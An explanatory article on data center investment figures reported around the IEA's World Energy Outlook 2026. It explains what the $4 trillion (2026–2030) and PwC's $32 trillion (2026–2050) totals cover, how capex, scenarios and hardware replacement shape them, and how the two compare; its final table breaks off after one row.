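# The $4 trillion and $32 trillion data center figures reported with the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026

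## What did the IEA publish in November 2026, and what does it mean by investment?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that collects energy statistics, models future supply and demand, and advises governments on energy policy. Industrial countries founded it in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. It now has 32 member countries and 13 association countries, according to Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA special report. Its work began with oil security and now covers all fuels, electricity markets and energy efficiency.

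The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* is an annual report on where the world's energy system may be heading. The 2026 edition appeared on 19 November 2026, according to the web page for one of its chapters, *The Stated Policies Scenario* (IEA, 2026). It came out near the end of the United Nations climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, and during an energy shock that followed the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Evans (2026) counts the Outlook among the most influential annual studies of energy trends in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Evans's highlights from this edition include a possible peak in carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 and a rise in demand for cooling, but not data centers.

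The technology press paid far more attention to data centers, which are buildings full of computers that store and process data. Reporters put very large sums of money beside the agency's projection of how much electricity these buildings will use. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, wrote of $4 trillion in spending. Udinmwen (2026), in *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*, used $32 trillion, which is not an IEA estimate. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing which years they span and what they count.

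### Scenarios and the 2030 demand figure

The Outlook contains scenarios, in which modellers calculate the energy system that would follow from a set of assumptions about policy, prices and technology. The results include figures such as approximate demand in 2030 if those assumptions hold. Nobody assigns a probability to the assumptions. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), an IEA text from the previous edition, refers to the agency's scenarios, "none of which is a forecast".

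Evans describes three main scenarios in the 2026 edition. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have already written into law or brought into force, so in effect it assumes that they all abandon the further plans they have announced. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force, and leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them. For the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, the modellers start with a limit of 1.5C on global warming in 2100 and work out what would have to happen, from today's energy system onwards, to meet it. Evans adds that the main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite the Hormuz shock.

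The data center figure belongs to the Stated Policies Scenario. In that scenario, data centers could use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gives the same total and calls it double the current level, which puts today's use at about 500 terawatt-hours. Both reports cover all data centers. Morales's headline ties the doubling to AI data centers, the subset that companies build mainly to train or run AI models.

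To double between 2025 and 2030, data center electricity use would have to grow by about 15% a year. It grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Growth could therefore slow slightly and still match the scenario.

Despite the name "Stated Policies", the 2030 figure depends only partly on government policy. The agency traces AI's energy demand to three trends it calls uncertain: efficiency improvements, surging uptake, and changes in what the models can do. New assumptions about chip efficiency would change the 2030 figure even if government policies stayed the same.

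The IEA also makes forecasts, over shorter periods. *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the summary of its mid-year electricity report, forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026. News stories often call the 1,000 terawatt-hours a forecast too, but that figure comes from a scenario.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which a site uses energy or a plant supplies it. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of one gigawatt uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year, or 8.76 TWh.

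In the scenario, annual electricity demand grows from about 500 to about 1,000 TWh, an increase of about 500 TWh. One gigawatt running continuously for a year supplies 8.76 TWh, so the extra demand equals the output of about 57 GW of power stations running continuously.

The 57 GW figure is an average rate. Power companies need more capacity than that because they have to build for the highest demand they expect, plus a margin for plants that are out of service. Developers describe a project by the most power it could draw, so converting its gigawatts into terawatt-hours requires an estimate of the percentage of full power it will use on average. Morales mentions 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW. Together they would use 438 TWh a year at constant full power, or about 307 TWh at an average of 70%.

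The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects it to use 30,700 TWh in 2027, according to changemakr.asia (2026). That is an increase of about 1,050 TWh a year. A thousand terawatt-hours is about 3.5% of the 2025 total. In the Stated Policies Scenario, data centers add about 100 TWh a year up to 2030. On these numbers, they account for roughly a tenth of the growth in demand, and most of the rest comes from industry, appliances, air conditioning and electric vehicles.

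### Investment as capital expenditure

The IEA uses "investment" to mean spending on long-lived physical assets such as chips, buildings and power plants, which accountants call capital expenditure, or capex. It describes its yearly investment survey, *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), as a record of "capital flows to different types of energy projects". Buying shares in a chip maker or a stake in an AI company is also investment in everyday financial language, but the IEA leaves it out because a share purchase moves money from one owner to another without building anything.

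Capex also leaves out running costs such as electricity. A total that included them would be hard to interpret, because a company buys a chip once but pays for its power every month. Electricity also costs much less than the investment. At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, 1,000 TWh would cost $80 billion a year. The previous Outlook put data center investment at $580 billion for 2025, more than the world was investing in oil supply, as Fortune (2025) reported.

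The $580 billion is an annual figure. Cumulative investment is capex added up over several years, so the first and last years are needed to interpret it. Reporters often cite annual and cumulative figures together, and company accounts provide more annual figures. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capex in 2025 and were on course to raise it by 75% in 2026, which implies more than $700 billion that year. Company capex differs from data center investment because it includes everything else the five companies build and excludes data centers that others pay for.

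Long projections include hardware replacement, which means buying new chips and servers when the old ones wear out or become uncompetitive. A building can last for decades, but the computers inside it are replaced every few years. Most of the money spent over five years buys additional capacity, but over 25 years an operator may refit the same hall several times, and each refit adds to the cumulative total without adding a building.

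Inflation works in the same direction. IEA outlooks usually state investment in constant dollars, which value every year's spending at the prices of one recent year. Other forecasters may use current dollars, which value each year's spending at the prices expected in that year, so the total grows even when the quantity of equipment does not. The gap between the two methods widens with every year added to the forecast.

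An invented example shows how much these choices can change a headline figure. Suppose the world spends $500 billion on data centers in year 1, and spending rises by $100 billion a year to $900 billion in year 5, then stays there until year 25, all in constant dollars. For simplicity, everything bought lasts exactly five years, and the owners then replace it at the same cost.

| What the total counts | Total |
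|---|---|
| Year 5 alone | $0.9 trillion |
| Years 1 to 5 | $3.5 trillion |
| Years 1 to 5, only the spending above the year 1 rate | $1.0 trillion |
| Years 1 to 25 | $21.5 trillion |
| Years 1 to 25, in current dollars with 2% inflation | $27.8 trillion |
| Years 1 to 25, without replacement | $4.5 trillion |

Every row describes the same purchases, but the largest total is about 30 times the smallest. A journalist could report any of them in a headline as "data center spending" without an arithmetic error. In the last row, $17 trillion of the $21.5 trillion spent over 25 years replaces equipment, and only $4.5 trillion enlarges the stock. The five-year lifetime exaggerates the share spent on replacement, since buildings, cooling plant and electrical equipment last much longer than servers. With realistic lifetimes, that share would be smaller but still large over 25 years. The row that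 counts only spending above the year 1 rate shows why readers who see "extra" or "additional" investment in a report need to find out what it is additional to.

### What lies inside the boundary

A total also depends on which data centers it covers. A figure for all data centers is too large to use for AI alone, because it includes sites that store company records and stream video. AI data centers are a much smaller group, but they are growing faster. The IEA found that electricity use rose by 50% in 2025 at AI-focused data centers, against 17% for all data centers together. Unless the others cut their use, the AI-focused ones cannot have consumed more than about a third of data center electricity in 2024, because 50% growth in any larger share would by itself have pushed the total up by more than 17%. Their share of new spending can be far higher than their share of current electricity use,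 since the spending goes on what companies are adding.

*World Energy Investment 2026* has chapters on fuel supply and on power. Fuel supply covers oil, gas, coal, critical minerals and low-emissions fuels. Power covers power plants of every kind, battery storage, and the grid, meaning the transmission lines, distribution lines and substations that carry electricity from the plants to users. Data centers consume energy rather than supply it, and the IEA counts spending on their chips, servers and buildings separately. A complete estimate of data center investment can therefore exclude the power plants that supply the electricity.

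A utility usually builds that power station and records the capex. It then recovers the money over decades through electricity bills, which the data center's owner records as a running cost. Adding the utility's capex to the data center's electricity bills counts part of the plant twice. Adding the utility's capex to the data center's capex avoids this, except where developers build on-site generation, meaning power plants at the data center itself, with or without a grid connection. The cost of an on-site gas turbine may appear in the data center's budget, in a survey of power investment, or in both.

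The power infrastructure needed for identical data centers also varies by region. Kitson reports that natural gas is expected to supply around 60% of the electricity for large data centers in the United States by 2030, and that coal is expected to meet nearly half the needs of AI data centers in China. In the European Union, renewable sources are expected to cover about 70% of data centers' electricity. A gas plant, a coal plant and a wind farm with batteries differ in construction costs, fuel use and grid connections, so the price of a data center gives little indication of the power investment that goes with it.

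## What does the $4 trillion cover?

The $4 trillion is the IEA's estimate of investment in all the world's data centers, not just those used for AI. It almost certainly covers the five years from 2026 to 2030. That is an average of about $800 billion a year, compared with $565 billion in 2025. Parts of this are inferred, because the press reports don't give the first year, the scenario or the price basis.

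### From the headline to the IEA's sentence

The headline of Morales's article, published the day the Outlook appeared, has power demand at AI data centers doubling "thanks to $4 trillion in spending". Two Chinese news items from the same day stay closer to the agency's own wording. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), taken from Jiemian News, relays a sentence from the Outlook saying that investors put $565 billion into data centers in 2025 and will put in about $4 trillion worldwide by 2030. Zhitong Finance's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026) gives the same figures and describes the $4 trillion as cumulative, which rules out $4 trillion a year. The two items share so many details that they probably draw on one agency story, so the second adds little independent support.

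In an IEA document from April 2026, Spencer and Singh wrote that the agency's estimates of data center growth imply cumulative investment of $3.9 trillion "between 2026 and 2030". The IEA's November figure of $4 trillion also runs to 2030 and matches the earlier one after rounding. In the sentence that Eastmoney relays, it comes directly after a figure for 2025. All of this is consistent with the $4 trillion covering a period that starts in 2026.

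The $4 trillion most likely belongs to the Stated Policies Scenario, though the press reports do not confirm it. Euronews places the 1,000 TWh of electricity demand in that scenario, but neither Chinese item gives a scenario for the $4 trillion. The April figure of $3.9 trillion comes from a separate set of projections, made for data centers alone, whose central case has them using 950 TWh in 2030. The inference rests on the ratio of dollars to growth in electricity use, which is nearly the same in both documents. In April, $3.9 trillion accompanied growth of 465 TWh, or about $8.4 billion for each additional terawatt-hour. In November, $4 trillion accompanied growth of roughly 500 TWh, or about $8 billion for each.

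They do not state the price basis either. If the IEA followed its usual practice, the $4 trillion is in 2025 prices or those of a nearby year. The choice makes little difference over five years. At 2% annual inflation, $4 trillion in 2025 prices would be about $4.25 trillion in the prices of the years when companies spend it.

### How much of it is for AI

Eastmoney describes the $4 trillion as investment in data centers worldwide. About three-quarters of the new investment goes to sites for training and running AI, and the rest goes to older uses such as cloud storage and video streaming. Morales's headline is too narrow because it attributes the whole sum to AI data centers.

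"New investment" could mean everything spent after 2025, in which case AI's share is about $3 trillion. Zhitong Finance puts AI's share at three-quarters of the expected growth, which could mean only the spending above the 2025 rate. Five more years at $565 billion a year would come to about $2.8 trillion. That would leave $1.2 trillion of the $4 trillion as growth, and AI's three-quarters of it would be about $0.9 trillion. AI would also account for some of the $2.8 trillion, but the items do not include that figure.

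The electricity projections make the $3 trillion reading plausible. In Spencer and Singh's central case, AI-focused data centers' consumption more than triples to about 465 TWh in 2030. It must therefore have been less than 155 TWh in 2025, so these centers account for at least 310 TWh, or two-thirds, of the 465 TWh growth across all data centers. AI servers cost far more per kilowatt than ordinary ones, so AI's share of the spending should be higher than its share of the electricity growth.

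### "An extra $4 trillion"

Udinmwen's TechRadar article with $32 trillion in its headline has a second headline with the words "an extra $4 trillion in spending kicks in". A reader would naturally take "extra" to mean on top of what the world would have spent anyway.

On that reading, if the world would otherwise have kept spending $565 billion a year, or $2.8 trillion over five years, an extra $4 trillion would raise the five-year total to $6.8 trillion. That is 75% more than the IEA's April figure and comes to nearly $1.4 trillion a year. On the IEA's numbers, spending above the 2025 rate is about $1.2 trillion, less than a third of what the TechRadar wording suggests.

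The $4 trillion is "extra" only in the weak sense that it comes after the $565 billion of 2025 and does not include it. The IEA could have measured against another baseline, such as a world without AI, but neither Chinese item mentions one.

### The annual figures

The IEA put 2024 data center investment at about $0.5 trillion. For 2025, its November 2025 Outlook projected $580 billion, which the agency revised to $565 billion a year later. The revision is less than 3%, about what one would expect when an estimate made before the end of the year is updated afterward.

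The comparison with oil supply uses a 2025 spending figure of $540 billion, which Argus Media attributed to Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director. The revised data center figure of $565 billion is still higher, by $25 billion instead of $40 billion, provided the IEA has not revised the oil figure too. The IEA makes a different but easily confused comparison in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which finds that the capex of just five technology companies exceeds world investment in oil and natural gas production.

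The $4 trillion covers five years of data center spending, an average of $800 billion a year. It is not directly comparable with annual energy investment, which the IEA expects to reach $3.4 trillion in 2026, according to *World Energy Investment 2026*. The data center average is a little under a quarter of that total and is in addition to it.

How much the $4 trillion implies per year depends on the period.

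| Period | Years | Average per year | Compared with $565 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 | $800 billion | 42% higher |
| 2025 to 2030 | 6 | $667 billion | 18% higher |
| 2027 to 2030 | 4 | $1,000 billion | 77% higher |

Besides the problem with the wording, the six-year reading implies average spending after 2025 that is lower than the capex already announced for 2026. Subtracting 2025 would leave about $3.4 trillion for the following five years, or $687 billion a year. According to Spencer and Singh, leading hyperscalers and "neo-clouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) have announced capex of $715 billion for 2026 alone. Under the four-year reading, adding 2026 would bring the five-year total to near $5 trillion, well above the April figure.

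An average also doesn't show how spending changes from year to year. If spending grew at a constant rate from $565 billion in 2025, it would have to grow by about 12% a year to add up to $4 trillion, and would reach about $990 billion in 2030. It grew at roughly that rate between 2024 and 2025.

Company plans for 2026 do not fit such a smooth path. The $715 billion is 75% more than the same companies spent in 2025, an increase of about $306 billion. If the whole increase went to data centers and every other investor held spending flat, world investment in 2026 would be about $870 billion. That would leave $3.1 trillion for the next four years, or about $780 billion a year. If the other investors also raised their spending by 75%, the 2026 total would be about $990 billion, and the average for the next four years would fall to about $750 billion. The higher 2026 total is close to Bank of America's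 projection of $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026).

In either case, annual spending would fall after 2026. Some of the companies' capex goes to things other than data centers, but even if only four-fifths of the increase went to data centers, annual spending on them would level off rather than grow. The IEA's total is therefore hard to reconcile with the announced budgets if spending keeps growing after 2026.

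The IEA's method probably explains part of the gap. Spencer and Singh write that the growth estimates "imply" the investment, which suggests that the IEA started from physical capacity and applied a cost to it rather than adding up company budgets. Its demand model uses server shipments, which depend on what factories can make. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is scarce and may stay so until at least late 2027. Analysts cited in the report estimate that production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Companies can announce budgets faster than suppliers can fill their orders, so some of the money may be spent later or go toward higher prices. If prices rise more than the IEA assumed, the same data centers will cost more than $4 trillion.

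### Change since the 2025 report

The agency's first special report on the subject, *Energy and AI*, appeared in April 2025. It analyzed the total investment needed in data centers and related energy infrastructure, and its central projection had data centers' electricity use more than doubling by 2030. Spencer and Singh updated that projection a year later but changed it little. They judged that equipment shortages and slow grid connections would roughly offset booming investment and longer lists of planned projects up to 2030.

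Cumulative totals from the two reports are comparable only if they cover the same years. A total for 2026 to 2030 leaves out the $565 billion invested in 2025, so it could be lower than a total for 2025 to 2030 even while the IEA expected investment to rise every year.

Prices could also change the total even if electricity demand stayed the same. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, according to Spencer and Singh. Leading AI chip systems are also using more memory, from under 150 gigabytes in 2023 to more than 1,000 by 2027. Both trends raise the cost of a server without necessarily adding much to the power it uses.

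The figure rose by less than 3%, from $3.9 trillion in April 2026 to about $4 trillion in November. Projected data center electricity demand for 2030 rose by about 5% between the two documents, from 950 to roughly 1,000 TWh, so this increase needs no such explanation.

### What the money buys

Capital spending on a data center has four main parts. The first is chips and servers, which do the computing. The second is networking and storage equipment, which connects the servers and holds the data. The third is the building and its land. The fourth is on-site power and cooling equipment, such as transformers, switchgear, batteries, backup generators and chillers.

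The press accounts of the $4 trillion do not divide it among these parts. The best evidence on the split is Spencer and Singh's estimate that a cutting-edge AI data center has a capital cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including IT equipment. They note that this is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power plant. That comparison implies that a nuclear plant costs between $4,000 and $10,000 per kilowatt, which covers a very large amount of concrete, steel, cooling plant and electrical equipment.

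If everything in the data center except the computers cost as much per kilowatt as the nuclear plant, it would make up between a tenth and a fifth of the total cost. At $15,000 per kilowatt, an assumed figure well above the nuclear range, that share would be 30% to 38%, leaving more than 60% for chips, servers, networking and storage. These are bounds for the most advanced AI sites, not measured shares. An ordinary data center has cheaper servers, so everything else takes up a larger share of its budget.

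The electrical and cooling equipment is also changing quickly. The power drawn by a given volume of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and Spencer and Singh expect another fourfold increase by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then have the peak demand of 65 households. According to the IEA, an AI data center has to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 natural gas boilers produce. The load can also swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators install batteries. Each of these needs adds equipment that older servers did not require.

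The unit cost also allows a rough check on the $4 trillion. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, reports that the IEA expects 120 GW of new data center capacity by the end of the decade, with more than three-quarters of it for AI servers. This figure is secondhand, from a minor news site. Dividing $4 trillion by 120 GW gives about $33,000 per kilowatt, which is somewhat below the range for cutting-edge AI sites, as expected for a mix of AI and ordinary sites. However, 90 GW of AI capacity at $40,000 per kilowatt would cost $3.6 trillion, leaving only $0.4 trillion for everything else. At $50,000, it would cost $4.5 trillion, more than the total.

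The $4 trillion could cover more than the arithmetic suggests, because not every AI site is cutting-edge. The timing of payments could also make a difference. A data center takes two or three years to build, as O'Sullivan notes, so companies paid before 2026 for some of the capacity that opens in the period, and will pay before 2030 for some that opens later. Replacing hardware would have the opposite effect. The arithmetic leaves little room for that spending, and the press reports do not explain how the IEA treats it.

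A second check uses only the agency's own numbers. In Spencer and Singh's central case, companies add about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, that costs $800 billion to $1 trillion a year. If spending grew steadily to a total of $4 trillion, it would reach a similar level in 2030, $990 billion. The 20 GW excludes cooling, so the cost per kilowatt may be measured on a slightly different basis, but the two results are still roughly consistent.

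### Where the power equipment falls

A reader who wants to know whether the $4 trillion already pays for the electricity supply needs the boundary item by item.

| Item | Inside the $4 trillion? |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Yes |
| Networking and storage | Yes, as IT equipment |
| Building | Yes |
| Land | Unconfirmed |
| Power and cooling equipment inside the site | Very likely |
| On-site power plant | Unconfirmed |
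| Grid connection | Unconfirmed |
| Off-site power plants and the wider grid | No |

It is unclear whether the $4 trillion includes land. Companies record land purchases as capex, but buying a plot, like buying shares, builds nothing. The figure excludes borrowing. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, according to Spencer and Singh, and that money helps pay for the capex, so adding it to data center investment would count the same spending twice.

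Whether the $4 trillion includes on-site generation makes little difference to the total. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 GW of on-site natural gas plants to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Gas plants are much cheaper than nuclear ones, but even at $10,000 per kilowatt, the top of the range for a nuclear plant, 27 GW would cost $270 billion, or about 7% of $4 trillion. Batteries are easier to classify, because the same report projects 20 to 25 GW of battery storage inside data centers by 2030, which makes them part of the site's own equipment.

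It is less clear whether the $4 trillion includes grid connections, because the developer, the utility or both may own the substation and the line to the site. The IEA's description of the 2025 report lists "data centres and related energy infrastructure" as two separate needs, so most of the power stations, transmission lines and distribution networks that will supply these buildings require money beyond the $4 trillion.

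## Where does the $32 trillion come from, and is it consistent with the $4 trillion?

The $32 trillion almost certainly comes from PwC, an accounting and consulting network. In September 2026, PwC published a projection of $31.6 trillion in data center capital spending from 2026 through 2050, which it had commissioned from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. This is broadly consistent with the IEA's $4 trillion because PwC's projection covers 20 more years, and about 85% of the spending falls in those years. For 2026 to 2030, PwC's annual figures add up to about $4.75 trillion, roughly a fifth more than the IEA's total.

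### The TechRadar headline

Udinmwen's article appeared on TechRadar on 24 November 2026, five days after the Outlook, under several headlines. In one, the IEA warns that AI's "$32 trillion data center boom" may overload electricity networks and raise what households pay. That headline attributes only the warning to the IEA and gives no source for the $32 trillion. Another headline mentions the $4 trillion, and a reader who sees both could easily conclude that the agency had estimated both sums.

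PwC is the most likely source of the $32 trillion figure. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center investment projected to hit $32 trillion by 2050* had already rounded PwC's $31.6 trillion to $32 trillion on 2 September. Future publishes both Tom's Hardware and TechRadar. Morales wrote both the September article about PwC's projection and the November article about the IEA's $4 trillion. Udinmwen's article has much the same headline as the November one, including the comparison with Great Britain.

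The match is still an inference. The IEA's known totals for data centers stop at 2030. An IEA total through 2050 could also be near $32 trillion, since that would require only about $1.4 trillion a year after 2030. But Eastmoney's account of the Outlook includes no such total, and two separate forecasts would be unlikely to agree that closely over 25 years.

### How PwC and Oxford Economics reached $31.6 trillion

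The press release for the study, PwC's *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (2026), presents the $32 trillion as investment in AI infrastructure, but the model covers data centers of every kind, including those that run ordinary cloud services and storage. It includes 46 countries and territories that make up most of the world economy.

Oxford Economics worked in three stages. It first estimated demand from the long-run relationship between a country's economic output and its use of digital services. For each country, it used a logistic curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and scaled the result by the country's expected economic growth. This produced a global forecast of data center capacity in megawatts of IT load, the power that computing equipment draws, excluding cooling.

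The forecasters then divided the capacity among countries. They estimated each country's advantages using a statistical model with 11 variables, including electricity prices, power line losses and the presence of hyperscalers. For the years to 2030, they also considered projects that developers already plan.

Finally, they converted megawatts into dollars using construction costs from an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, along with research on the cost of computing equipment.

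The resulting capex has two components. "Buildings and structures" includes a site's power and cooling systems. "ICT equipment" (information and communications technology) means servers, chips, storage and networking hardware. PwC mentions utility connections as part of a site's long-lived infrastructure, so its figure may include some of the cost of connecting to the grid. Neither component includes off-site power plants or the wider grid, which the IEA's $4 trillion also excludes.

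All the amounts are in real dollars, so general inflation does not increase the 25-year total. PwC lists the IEA among the sources for its capacity forecast, so agreement between the two organizations is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated forecasts would be.

The $31.6 trillion covers 25 years, from 2026 through 2050. Tom's Hardware gave the period as "the next decade and a half", although its headline has the correct end date. Over 15 years, $31.6 trillion would average $2.1 trillion a year, which is more than PwC expects companies to spend even in 2050. PwC's annual figures imply only about $16 trillion to $18 trillion for the first 15 years.

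### The range and the regional split

The $31.6 trillion is the total in PwC's baseline scenario. The total rises to nearly $50 trillion if AI adoption is faster and falls to about $22 trillion if it is slower. PwC does not assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

The upside case makes the demanding assumption that AI use in every country grows at the rate seen so far in the United Arab Emirates, a small, wealthy state with the highest adoption of any country. In the slower case, operators first buy fewer AI chips, then build fewer data centers as unused capacity becomes visible.

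PwC also tested two political disruptions. Much tighter export controls on advanced chips would cut annual spending to about half the baseline by 2030, or roughly $550 billion, which is close to what the IEA says the world invested in 2025. Spending would then recover and end 8% above the baseline in 2050, but the cumulative total would be about $6 trillion lower. If governments instead insisted on keeping critical computing within their borders, the total would fall by only 7%, and much of the remaining investment would move between regions.

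| Region | Baseline, 2026 to 2050 | Share of total | With tighter chip controls | With more domestic hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | $16.5 trillion | 52% | $13.8 trillion | $13.7 trillion |
| Asia-Pacific | $8.2 trillion | 26% | $6.4 trillion | $8.8 trillion |
| Europe | $5.6 trillion | 18% | $4.3 trillion | about $5.6 trillion |
| Middle East | $1.1 trillion | 3% | $0.8 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
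| Africa | $0.26 trillion | 1% | $0.19 trillion | $0.28 trillion |
| World | $31.6 trillion | 100% | $25.5 trillion | $29.5 trillion |

The United States accounts for $15.1 trillion, or 48% of the baseline total. PwC attributes this to the country's chip industry, hyperscalers and AI developers. Their concentration there also makes the US figure sensitive to how quickly AI is adopted. In the upside case, the total for the Americas rises by $10.6 trillion to $27.1 trillion, which is more than half of the worldwide increase.

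Europe's total rises by only 23% in that case, because power shortages and slow planning already hold down its baseline. Asia-Pacific has the widest range in percentage terms, from 34% below the baseline to 69% above it. Africa's spending depends least on AI, since most of it goes to basic digital infrastructure that the continent would need anyway.

### How hardware replacement enlarges the total

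PwC assumes that operators replace ICT equipment every four to six years, which means they buy it three to five times over a building's 20-year life. Data Center Frontier's *PwC Maps $31.6 Trillion AI Data Center Buildout Through 2050* treats this cycle as more important than the headline total, because the equipment has a shorter economic life than the building.

Operators often have reason to replace chips that still work, especially when power is scarce. A data center can draw only as much power as its grid connection and electrical equipment allow, and newer chips do more computing with each kilowatt, so an operator could earn more by using an old chip's power to run a new one.

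Total spending depends heavily on how often operators replace their equipment. Suppose a data center holds $10 billion of equipment and each new set costs the same as the last. Over 24 years, an operator would buy six sets for $60 billion on a four-year cycle, or four sets for $40 billion on a six-year cycle, for the same size building.

In PwC's baseline, ICT equipment accounts for 70% of capex in 2026 and 93% in 2050. Those shares of the annual totals imply that equipment spending triples from $560 billion to nearly $1.7 trillion, while spending on buildings falls from $240 billion to about $126 billion. The 2026 figure for buildings is close to the $252 billion that a separate PwC outlook on world infrastructure gives for investment in data center buildings in 2027, according to BizTechReports' *Global infrastructure spending to top $150 trillion through 2050* (2026).

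PwC contrasts data centers with earlier infrastructure, where spending fell once companies had built the network. But in PwC's own figures, data center construction spending is also lower in 2050 than in 2026. Annual capex keeps rising because equipment spending grows by more than construction spending falls.

Based on these figures, a rough estimate is that replacing equipment accounts for about 60% of the $31.6 trillion. This assumes that the equipment share rises evenly from 70% to 93%, and that operators replace all equipment after five years at the same cost. Equipment bought between 2026 and 2045 would then be replaced by 2050. On a spending path that totals about $31.6 trillion, those replacements would cost about $19 trillion. That sum would be about $20 trillion with a four-year cycle and about $17 trillion with a six-year cycle. All three estimates would be somewhat larger if they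 included replacing equipment bought before 2026.

PwC writes that each dollar of construction commits the market to roughly $12 of future ICT spending. This makes more sense as a figure for one building over its whole life than for the 25-year total. In 2026 the market spends $2.33 on equipment for every dollar of construction, and five rounds of equipment at that rate would come to $11.67. Over the 25 years, the ratio is only about five to one if the equipment share rises evenly, with about $26 trillion spent on equipment and a little over $5 trillion on buildings. For a building finished in 2045, most of the five rounds would fall after 2050 and outside the $31.6 trillion.

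Two assumptions about equipment affect the total most, and one is how long the equipment lasts. Tom's Hardware cites a Google architect who put the service life of a data center GPU (graphics processing unit, the main type of chip for AI) at only one to three years. If operators had to replace chips that often and kept the same capacity running, they would spend far more than PwC projects. They could instead build less or run the chips less hard.

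The other is the cost of equipment per megawatt. Oxford Economics measured capacity in megawatts, so faster chips increase the computing done per megawatt but don't lower the cost of equipping it. In the model, the cost per megawatt rises over time as GPUs make up a larger share of the equipment. PwC assumes no sudden change in chip prices. About $26 trillion of the total goes to equipment, so each 10% cut in its average cost would lower the total by about $2.6 trillion.

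Replacement chips can often use a building's existing grid connection, although denser racks may require more power and cooling. The roughly $19 trillion spent on replacement therefore creates less need for new power plants than the same amount spent on additional data centers would.

### Railways, electrification and the internet

PwC writes that the AI build-out "dwarfs" railways, electrification and the internet. It supports the comparison with totals for railways and the internet, both adjusted to 2025 dollars using US consumer prices, but gives no total for electrification.

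| Build-out | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways in Britain and the United States | 1840 to 1900 | $0.72 trillion | $12 billion |
| Internet | 1996 to 2001 | $3.29 trillion | $548 billion |
| Data centers, PwC's baseline | 2026 to 2050 | $31.6 trillion | $1,264 billion |

The data center total is about 44 times the railway total and nearly 10 times the internet total. PwC calls its figures "orders of magnitude larger" than either. That overstates the comparison with the internet, since one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Much of the gap with the internet comes from comparing 25 years of data center spending with six years of internet spending. Per year, data center spending averages 2.3 times the internet build-out. The IEA's $565 billion estimate for data center spending in 2025 is only 3% above the internet's annual average.

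The internet and data center totals may also cover different areas. PwC took its internet total from research by the Federal Reserve and USTelecom, an American trade association, which suggests that the total covers only the United States. If it does, it should be compared with the American part of the data center baseline, which averages $604 billion a year, about 10% more than the internet's annual average.

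The railway comparison has a different weakness. It adjusts for consumer prices but not for the size of the economies, which were far smaller when the railways were built. Railway construction therefore took up a much larger share of their output than its $12 billion a year suggests. PwC's baseline averages roughly 1% of current world output. Spending as a share of national income would better measure how large each build-out was for the people who paid for it.

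The data center total includes several generations of equipment, while PwC's railway figure covers construction and its internet figure covers the initial build-out. Without the estimated $19 trillion of replacement spending, the baseline comes to about $13 trillion. That is still about four times the internet total, but it is spread over a period four times as long.

### The two sums over the same years

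PwC puts annual spending at roughly $0.8 trillion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050. If spending rises in a straight line from 2026 to 2030, it totals about $4.75 trillion over those five years. The IEA's $4 trillion almost certainly covers the same five years. Leaving 2026 out of the PwC total gives $3.95 trillion, which is closer to the IEA's figure but covers only four years.

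The press accounts don't include the IEA's annual figures, but assuming smooth growth from $565 billion in 2025, with a five-year total of $4 trillion, gives a reasonable approximation.

| Year | IEA, assuming smooth growth | PwC, on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.63 trillion | $0.80 trillion |
| 2027 | $0.71 trillion | $0.88 trillion |
| 2028 | $0.79 trillion | $0.95 trillion |
| 2029 | $0.88 trillion | $1.03 trillion |
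| 2030 | $0.99 trillion | $1.10 trillion |
| Total | $4.0 trillion | $4.75 trillion |

Most of the difference comes from the starting point. PwC's figure for 2026, $800 billion worldwide, is 42% above the IEA's for 2025. That would be a very large rise for one year, but company budgets make it plausible. The five technology companies in the IEA's count were on course for more than $700 billion of capex in 2026, even if not all of it goes to data centers. PwC's figure is therefore not high for 2026, and the IEA's actual path may also start above the smooth one.

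Part of the remaining gap could come from differences in what the two totals count. PwC explicitly includes hardware replacement, but it is unclear from the press accounts how the IEA treats it. PwC may also count more of the grid connection. However, PwC covers only 46 countries and territories, which makes its total lower than a world total would be, though probably not by much.

The years after 2030 account for nearly all of the difference between the two headline sums.

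| Part of PwC's total | Amount |
|---|---|
| The IEA's total for 2026 to 2030 | $4.0 trillion |
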